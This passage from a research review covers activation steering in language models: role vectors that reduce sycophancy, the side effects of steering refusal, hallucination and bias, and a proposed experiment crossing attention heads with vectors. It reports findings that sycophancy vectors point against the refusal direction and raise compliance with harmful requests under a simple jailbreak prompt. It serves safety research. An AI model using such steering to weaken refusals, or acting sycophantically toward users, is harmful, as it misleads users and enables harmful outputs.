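Pandey attributes the smaller overlap in Genadi and colleagues' study to differences in prompt format, and says the newer study avoids them by using identical templates for both tasks. But the newer study's templates are not identical, because the sycophancy template includes the question "Am I correct?" and the factual template includes a question about whether a statement is true or false.

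A better explanation seems to be that the two studies made different comparisons. Genadi and colleagues compared replies that gave in with replies that did not, after the same challenge from the user. Pandey compared cases where the user was wrong with cases where the user was right, regardless of how the model replied. Pandey's comparison is about correctness, so it should overlap more with a test of true and false statements. The smaller overlap, from Genadi and colleagues, is therefore more informative about the heads involved in giving in.

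### Role vectors used against sycophancy

A vector can also transfer when nobody has looked for shared heads. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used vectors from an existing library of roles against sycophancy. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays a role, such as a judge, and when it acts as its usual assistant. None of the vectors was built from examples of sycophancy.

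They compared vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with a difference-in-means vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They added each vector to the residual stream at one middle layer of Gemma 2 27B or Qwen 3 32B. The test had 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the answers, because Gemma strongly preferred option A.

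The score is the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer. The table gives the change in this score and the percentage-point change in how often the model agreed.

| Vector | Gemma, score | Gemma, agreement | Qwen, score | Qwen, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
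| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
| Random, at the sycophancy vector's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

Kelkar and colleagues report that the three roles achieved on average 68 per cent of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98 per cent on Qwen, as measured by the score. If the effect were measured by how often the models agreed, the percentages would be about 103 on Gemma and 62 on Qwen, which reverses the order of the two models.

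Neither measure is fully satisfactory. Gemma agreed with the user 59.7 per cent of the time without steering, and all four vectors brought that close to 50 per cent. A model that ignores the user's opinion would agree about 50 per cent of the time, but so would one that picks answers at random. On Qwen, random vectors changed the score by more than half as much as the purpose-built vector did. They had much less effect on how often Qwen agreed, so the agreement rate is stronger evidence for Skeptic and Devil's Advocate than the scores are.

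The role vectors seem distinct from the sycophancy vector, since their cosine similarity with it was always below 0.17 in absolute value. On Gemma, the critical roles' similarities were zero or slightly positive. The sycophancy vector points *towards* sycophancy, so this overlap has the wrong sign to explain the reduction in sycophancy. As with the two kinds of sycophancy in Llama, nearly perpendicular vectors can affect the same behaviour.

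A role's name did not reliably predict its effect. Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator did not consistently make the models more sycophantic. Two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy on both models, but on Qwen only when the researchers steered away from the role. The researchers left these two out of the main averages. The method still needs sycophancy examples, which the researchers used to choose each vector's strength and sign, though not to build the vector.

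To check whether the roles made Qwen disagree with everything, Kelkar and colleagues gave it eight true and eight false factual claims. With either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, Qwen gave the right fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it got 13 right and left three unresolved. The result is reassuring, but the test was small, and the researchers did not measure effects on refusal or general ability.

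### Measuring side effects across many behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested side effects much more broadly. They steered refusal, hallucination and bias in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. The four social behaviours they measured were sycophancy, favouring a company's own products, claiming human traits, and trying to keep the user in the conversation.

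They steered refusal only downwards because earlier work had found that inducing refusals makes models refuse everything. The results may therefore not apply to the refusal experiments in generative causal mediation.

Their entanglement score summarises how much everything except the target changes. If $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target behaviour and $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$, then

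$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Suppose steering changes the scores on three other datasets by +1, −2 and −10 points. The entanglement is then $\sqrt{(1 + 4 + 100)/3}$, or about 5.9. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out and gives large changes the most weight. But a gain raises entanglement as much as an equal loss, so Siu and colleagues separated the two and found that losses accounted for about 84 per cent of the total squared change.

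The next table gives the entanglement in percentage points, combining the three models and five steering methods.

| What changed | Steering refusal | Steering hallucination | Steering bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
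| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Refusal steering had the largest side effects overall, and social behaviours changed most. Almost all of that change was for the worse, with significantly worse results for sycophancy and for trying to keep the user talking. Most of the change in honesty and factual accuracy, however, was an improvement.

#### Side effects relative to success

Refusal steering may have had larger side effects partly because it worked better. The two strongest methods for refusal usually closed more than half of the gap between the unsteered score and the maximum, while bias steering never closed as much as a fifth. Siu and colleagues therefore also divide each method's success by its entanglement. For ACE, a method that removes a behaviour's direction but keeps a typical baseline value, this ratio was 6.0 to 9.7 for refusal and −1.0 to 1.2 for hallucination, where a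 negative ratio means that steering made the target behaviour worse. By this measure, hallucination steering had larger side effects relative to its success.

Chance also inflates the entanglement score, because squared changes can't cancel out. Each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts. If steering changed the verdict on 20 of 110 replies, with each change equally likely to go either way, that behaviour's score would typically move by about 4 points. So the 4.2 and 3.7 for social behaviours in the table could be mostly noise. The changes behind the 12.9 for refusal steering are too large and too consistently harmful for chance to explain.

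Siu and colleagues reduced side effects by steering only on prompts that resembled the ones they wanted to affect. For refusal, this was as successful as less restricted steering, and its side effects were close to those of their cautious default settings. The method worked poorly for bias because the test prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

All five methods change the residual stream, and one also changes the full output of attention and feed-forward layers. None acts on selected attention heads, so the benchmark's results don't show whether steering a few heads would have smaller side effects. Its entanglement score would be a good way to test this.

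### Sycophancy vectors and refusal

Steering sycophancy can also affect refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models refuse less.

The sycophancy vectors pointed partly against each model's refusal direction. To test whether this explained the increase in compliance with harmful requests, the researchers compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on compliance. When requests included a simple jailbreak prompt, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so the more a vector pointed against refusal, the more it increased compliance. The smallest model, Qwen 3B,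 showed no such relationship. Without the jailbreak prompt, steering usually changed compliance by less than 15 percentage points.

If $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, one can remove its share of a steering vector $v$ before using it:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

For $v = (3, -4)$ and $\hat{r} = (0, 1)$, this gives $(3, 0)$. The new vector no longer has a component pointing against refusal, so the side effect should disappear if that component caused all of it. But Li and colleagues found that the average side effect shrank by only 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models, and by 11 per cent in Qwen 3B.

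The cosine similarity predicts the side effect very well, but removing the component responsible for that similarity leaves most of the side effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) agrees that no single known direction isolates the part of a vector that weakens safety, but concludes that this part is geometrically separable from the part that produces the intended behaviour.

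People usually want to reduce sycophancy. If the relationship also holds when sycophancy is reduced, a less sycophantic model may refuse more often, even when the request is harmless. Li and colleagues found that steering with a vector aligned with the refusal direction caused more refusals of harmless requests, but that vector was for a different trait. Anyone steering sycophancy heads could check for this effect by counting refusals of harmless requests before and after steering.

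These results and those from *SteeringSafety* are consistent with a shared component for going along with the user, whether the user wants agreement or help with something harmful. But both studies steered the residual stream, and neither looked for heads that might write this component.

### A crossed test of heads and vectors

One experiment could distinguish shared heads, shared directions and side effects. The design below is a proposal, not a published protocol. It uses two behaviours, such as refusal and verse, and has four steps:

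1. Choose three equal-sized sets of heads: one for refusal, one for verse and one at random.
2. At each set, build one vector from the refusal prompts and another from the verse prompts.
3. Steer with each of the six combinations of heads and vector.
4. Score every set of replies for both refusal and verse, using new prompts.

A vector from one head can't be used directly at another, because the numbers in different heads' outputs have different meanings. "A verse vector at the refusal heads" therefore refers to a new difference in means, computed from the verse prompts at those heads.

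The next table gives four possible outcomes, with invented percentages. The first three columns of figures show how often the verse vector produces verse when applied at each set of heads. The last shows how often it causes refusals when applied at the refusal heads.

| Interpretation | Verse heads | Refusal heads | Random heads | Refusals caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 80 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
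| Shared heads, separate directions | 80 | 75 | 10 | 0 |
| Shared heads, with a side effect on refusal | 80 | 75 | 10 | 40 |
| Choice of heads hardly matters | 80 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The experiment needs to include random heads, because without them the second and fourth outcomes look the same. It should use several random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, since single sets gave erratic results in the generative causal mediation experiments.

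The third outcome would need a further check, because the verse vector might contain part of the refusal direction or might just disturb the model enough to make it refuse. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same heads would help distinguish these explanations. If it caused just as many refusals, there would be no reason to think that verse and refusal share a direction.

The two sets of heads may also overlap. If half of the refusal heads are also verse heads, a verse vector applied at the refusal heads might work only because of that half. Repeating the test without the shared heads would show whether the remaining refusal heads can produce verse.

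Each vector should have its own steering factor, chosen on separate prompts, because a factor that suits one set of heads may be too weak or too strong for another. Both behaviours also need room to change, so challenges to correct answers would be a better test of sycophancy than the haiku prompts. Some challenges to wrong answers should be included to detect whether steering has only made the model more likely to keep its answers, right or wrong.

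Adding sycophancy as a third behaviour would mean testing each of three vectors on four sets of heads, including the random set. Scoring all twelve combinations on all three behaviours would give 36 results, far fewer than the 16,200 settings in the generative causal mediation study.

None of the studies discussed so far ran this test for refusal, sycophancy and style, but several covered part of it. Izawa and colleagues steered several traits through the same three heads, but did not compare them with random heads. Baez and colleagues tested whether the vector for factual sycophancy affected opinion sycophancy, and vice versa, but they steered the residual stream rather than individual heads. Genadi and colleagues came closest. They measured how steering for truthfulness and steering against sycophancy each affected both behaviours, but they report no results for swapped or random heads.
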